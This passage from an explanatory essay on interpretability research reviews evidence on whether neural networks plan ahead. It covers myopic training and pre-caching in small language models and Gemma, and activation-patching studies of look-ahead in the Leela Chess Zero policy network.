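A model uses the same weights at every position, so if training strengthens a computation because it is useful at position 30, the model may also carry it out at position 5, where it has no use. This is a third way for a model to acquire information that doesn't help predict the next token, and myopic training doesn't remove it.

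In one of their toy tasks, myopic training did remove preparation for later tokens. The model reads ten random tokens and then has to output whichever token most often followed "A". It can do this by using its first layer to mark every token that follows an "A" and its second to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help it predict the next token while the input is still random. Normal models got the first output token right 99% of the time, and myopic ones 76%.

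Rofin and colleagues examined whether a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represented squares whose contents did not affect the next legal moves. It did, though less well than it represented other squares. The direct part of the gradient had no detectable effect on these representations. The pre-cached and shared parts both helped, and the shared part appeared to contribute more. This result comes from a single training run.

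They also trained small four-layer language models on 64-token extracts from TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. Myopic training reached a loss of 3.29 and normal training reached 2.53. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, a much larger model. Grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, developed about equally well under both kinds of training. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that records how far into the story a token is, at least in the middle layers.

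It isn't clear why the gap is so much larger. The text is different, the model has fewer layers to make up for missing preparation, and training lasted only 1,000 steps. The two groups also describe blocking the gradient from later errors at different points. In Wu and colleagues' version, a later error can still adjust the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into the keys and values an attention head reads. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that step, so later errors could not adjust those weights. If their code works this way, the myopic model is also worse at learning what to read from earlier positions, and that accounts for part of the 0.76. I would not take the 0.76 as a measure of how much stories require preparation.

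### A test in a larger model

Retraining a large model twice was too expensive, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took about 14,600 features from one layer, ablated each in turn, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their score for a feature $w$ is

$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

where $d_{i+1}$ is the change in the prediction of the next token and the other $d_j$ are the changes for the tokens after it. A high score means that the feature mainly affects later predictions, which they treat as a sign of pre-caching. The score describes the finished model, so it can't establish how the feature arose in training. Features with very high or very low scores were often related to code or other formal text.

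Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the same layer, using text from the Pile, and measured how much the map relied on each feature. At every distance they tested, up to five tokens, the more pre-cached a feature was, the less the map tended to rely on it. If models could anticipate later tokens because they had prepared for them, one would expect the map to rely more on pre-cached features. They call the result "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and attribute look-ahead to the similarity of the features needed at different positions, not to implicit planning.

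The result counts against a simple reading of *Future Lens*, in which decoding a later token from a hidden state shows that the model prepared for it. It is weaker evidence against pre-caching in general, because a prepared feature may be an intermediate result that doesn't identify any later token. In the toy task, the mark on a token that follows "A" is essential to the answer, but a linear map could predict little about the answer from one mark. Similarly, a feature for an open class definition in a program could affect many later lines without indicating which token comes five positions later.

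The inference from breadcrumbs to "no planning" is even weaker. Hanna and Ameisen found an "accountant" feature in Qwen-3 that meets their definition of planning. But because the feature immediately affects the choice between "a" and "an", it would tend to have a low $Q$, and this test would count it as direct.

### Why a small average gap leaves room for rhyme

Both papers average over text in which rhyme is rare, so a model could prepare for every rhyme with little effect on its myopia gap. Suppose one token in a thousand is a rhyme word, and preparing for it reduces the loss on that token by 1, which would be a large improvement. The average loss would fall by 0.001, less than a hundredth of GPT-2's myopia gap.

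The linear map has the same limitation. It is trained to predict the next few tokens of average text, so a feature that matters only in verse would hardly affect it. Ma and Rui's contrast between couplets and passages from the Pile suggests that such an average can hide large differences. A negative correlation across thousands of features could also hold even if a few were both pre-cached and informative about a later word.

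The gap therefore doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break in order to write it later. The shared part of the gradient could also explain the representation. A model has to find rhyme candidates at the end of a line, and because it uses the same weights at the line break, it might begin the search there even if training gave it no incentive to prepare.

A more direct test would be to train one model normally and one myopically on text that includes plenty of verse, then compare how well they rhyme and what they represent at the line break. If the myopic model still represented the rhyme there and wrote towards it, it must have learned to do so for some reason other than preparing for later words. No one appears to have run this experiment, and it might only be informative with a large model. Among open models, the clearest effects at the line break are in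 Gemma-3-27B, which is almost ten times the size of the largest model with a measured myopia gap.

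## Changing the internal states of a chess network that looks ahead

Testing whether a model's representation of the future changes its present choice is easier in chess than in verse. A couplet can end in many acceptable rhymes, but some chess positions have only one winning move, which wins only because of a particular later move. An experimenter who knows that later move can interfere with the network's representation of it and check whether the network still chooses the winning move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built around a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

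### A network that chooses in one pass

Leela normally combines its network with a search that tries out possible continuations. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the policy network, the part that suggests moves. It reads one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. It still plays well without the search. A bot using only a slightly smaller Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs.

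The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. It processes the 64 squares of the board where a language model would process tokens, so each square has its own hidden state after each layer. Attention can carry information from any square to any other. To score a move, the network uses the final hidden states of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, known as the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the hidden states of the squares those moves involve.

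Leela's developers trained this network to match the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. The network originally used the preceding positions of the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to ignore the preceding positions so that they could alter a board without inventing a game that led to it. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

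### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Even people play many positions by rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where these fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the third move is the first player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, which seems only to lose the knight if judged by that move alone. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

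The researchers discarded a puzzle if a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10% probability. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which keeps the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching also needs a second board to take hidden states from. If that board were very different, almost every hidden state would differ, and replacing one would reveal little about look-ahead. So for each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred boards with one small change, such as an extra pawn or a piece on another square. They kept the boards that cut the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it. From these,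 they chose the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

The chosen change therefore stops the winning move from working for a reason that the weak network does not detect. That reason probably involves later moves, but it might not, because a larger network may also have learned subtler rules of thumb.

### Interfering with the third move

Jenner and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one square at one layer with the state from the altered board. They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move. In the early layers, replacing the state of the altered square had the largest effect, because that square is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the first move's target square had the largest effect, because the network computes the move's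 score from that square's state.

In the middle layers, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Replacing its state at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. That effect averaged only 0.55, even though picking the largest of 61 effects favours the other squares.

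In the example, then, the state at h4 matters while the rook is still on d4. That could be for a reason other than looking ahead, such as h4 being important in the current position. Examining the attention heads helps narrow down the possible reasons.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. A head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how strongly information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting only this entry to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. Information from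 the square of a later move therefore helps to decide an earlier one. In most puzzles the entry mattered less, so the network probably has other routes for this information.

Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. In a rook head, each square mainly receives information from the squares a rook could reach from it. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network might use these heads to work out what the rook would do there.

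To test this, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. They left open the connection to the square the piece would come from, so the network could still process the move itself but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

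This is probably the best evidence that the network looks ahead, because the damage depends on which piece will arrive on the square. It is not conclusive, since rook heads presumably also help the network compute what rooks attack now.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move's target square, $t_3$, given the first move's, $t_1$. The probe has the same form as an attention head's comparison of two squares:

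$$P(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right),$$

where $h_y$ is the hidden state at square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. After layer 12 it was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so it could not simply work out the move from the placement of the pieces. A harder control would use a trained network that plays by rules of thumb, since training might make the answer easier to compute without any look-ahead. The choice of puzzles also helps the probe, because each has a nearly forced line that the network gets right.

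### How general the look-ahead is

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they do not fully describe its algorithm. Their selection of puzzles favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% of the original set. In the remaining puzzles the effects were weaker, and the one entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together. In the conference version, they add that their results also hold for the network's estimate of who will win, but this is limited support because that estimate and the choice of move are computed from mostly the same layers.

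*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and extended the analysis to longer lines. Head L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves shared a target square and the third went elsewhere. When all three squares differed, no single head stood out. L12H12 was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in longer lines without checkmate.

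The fifth move's target square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. The seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe could find it only slightly better than a probe on a random network could, so the network seems to look ahead about seven moves at most.

Given this variation, the network doesn't seem to use one general procedure for every position. However, L12H12 tended to respond to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. Despite some exceptions, this consistency suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of memorising each case.

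Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might recognise "knight sacrifice, then rook mate" as one familiar pattern and still depend on the information at h4. That would still count as look-ahead in the sense used here, because the network would represent a later move and use it to choose the present one. The distinction matters more for predicting how the network would handle unfamiliar positions.

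Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. To look for alternative lines, Cruz searched four million puzzles and found about 600 positions where Leela favored two first moves about equally, each with its own likely continuation. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

Both lines therefore influence the choice, but the network may not compare them directly. Its move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features most important for the top two moves overlapped by only 7% in a newer Leela network. Perhaps the network evaluates several lines in parallel and compares them only at the output. A search would also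 use the results from one line to decide which to examine next.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because in a failed puzzle they could not tell which line to look for. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied some of the failures. They fed the hidden states from each layer to the network's output step, leaving out the contributions of the later layers, to see which move the network favoured at that stage. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move was the favourite at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. These "forgotten puzzles" are not rare, given that the network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by similar criteria.

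The network still showed signs of look-ahead. The third move's target square and the entry in L12H12 both had outsized effects. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

But the network could represent the later moves and still use a rule of thumb to reach its intermediate answer. Sandmann and colleagues tested this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the winning move was still the network's top choice one layer before the end. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced the winning move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries. Also cutting the matching entry in another head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can take other routes. They show that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead in many of these puzzles, though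 not in all of them.

Something in the last layers then overrides the solution. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the winning move first just before the final MLP layer. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to favour safe play. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate a shift in the hidden states that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this shift at layer 13, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

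That figure supports their explanation, but it probably overstates how many hidden solutions the steering uncovered. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had favoured the right moves and there was therefore no complete solution to recover. Steering seems to make the network generally more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because many of them reward a sacrifice.

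The training objective doesn't appear to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, and the network is trained to match those visits. More likely, the network applies a pattern that works in ordinary games to positions where that pattern fails.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network, which assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a move that gave immediate checkmate. When they ablated a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%. They attribute the error to the network weighting defence too heavily, but the evidence comes from a single position.

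These failures make it harder to draw conclusions from finding look-ahead, because a network can represent the right future, use it to favour the right move, and still play something else. The same may be true of language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which a model is given false examples in its prompt, and its middle layers contain the correct answer but later layers replace it. A model that fails to rhyme may therefore have represented a suitable rhyme earlier.

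### From chess to language

Unlike *Future Lens*, the chess study tests whether information about the future affects the present choice. It uses thousands of puzzles, whereas Anthropic examined the words before the rhyme in only a few poems. The study shows that a transformer can learn to use later moves to choose its current one without anyone designing it to. Jenner and colleagues say this allows no immediate conclusions about language models, and there are several reasons to agree.

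Leela, the chess network, differs from a language model in where it can represent a future move. The square h4 has its own hidden state from the start, so the network has an obvious place to represent a rook arriving there, and experimenters know where to intervene. A word that a language model has not yet written has no position, so the model has to store any plan for it at one or more earlier tokens, and experimenters have to find out which. Leela's attention also runs in all directions, so it can pass information back and forth between the squares of earlier and later moves, while a language model's attention only carries information forwards.

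Leela was also trained differently from a language model. It learned to predict the results of searches that had already explored the consequences of each move, which rewards look-ahead more directly than predicting ordinary text does. But networks can also learn to plan without learning from a search, as some did when they learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed how such networks played by intervening on their internal plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reduced the solve rate by 57.6% by erasing stored information about future moves.

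The contrast with Leela is also smaller for reasoning models, which developers train by sampling many attempts at a problem and making the successful ones more likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's training because in both cases the network learns from what a search has found. The comparison is a reason to test whether reasoning models look ahead more than other language models, but it is not evidence that they do.

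Looking ahead also helps unusually often in chess. In the selected puzzles, the right move depends on what happens two turns later, while most words in ordinary text can be predicted well without settling on a particular later word. The closest parallel in language is the choice between "a" and "an", where representing what comes next also improves the immediate output. The chess result therefore provides no evidence for or against pre-caching. Leela chooses one move per pass, and its training includes no later error that preparation could reduce.

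The chess study covers only part of what planning means for a language model. After the opponent replies, Leela starts again from the new board, with no access to its earlier hidden states. Its representation of the rook move to h4 can therefore help bring about that move only by leading it to play the knight move first. A language model could instead store "rabbit" until the rhyme is due, without using it to shape the words before it. Because Leela can't store a move this way, the chess result is most relevant to backward planning, in which a later goal shapes the steps leading to it.
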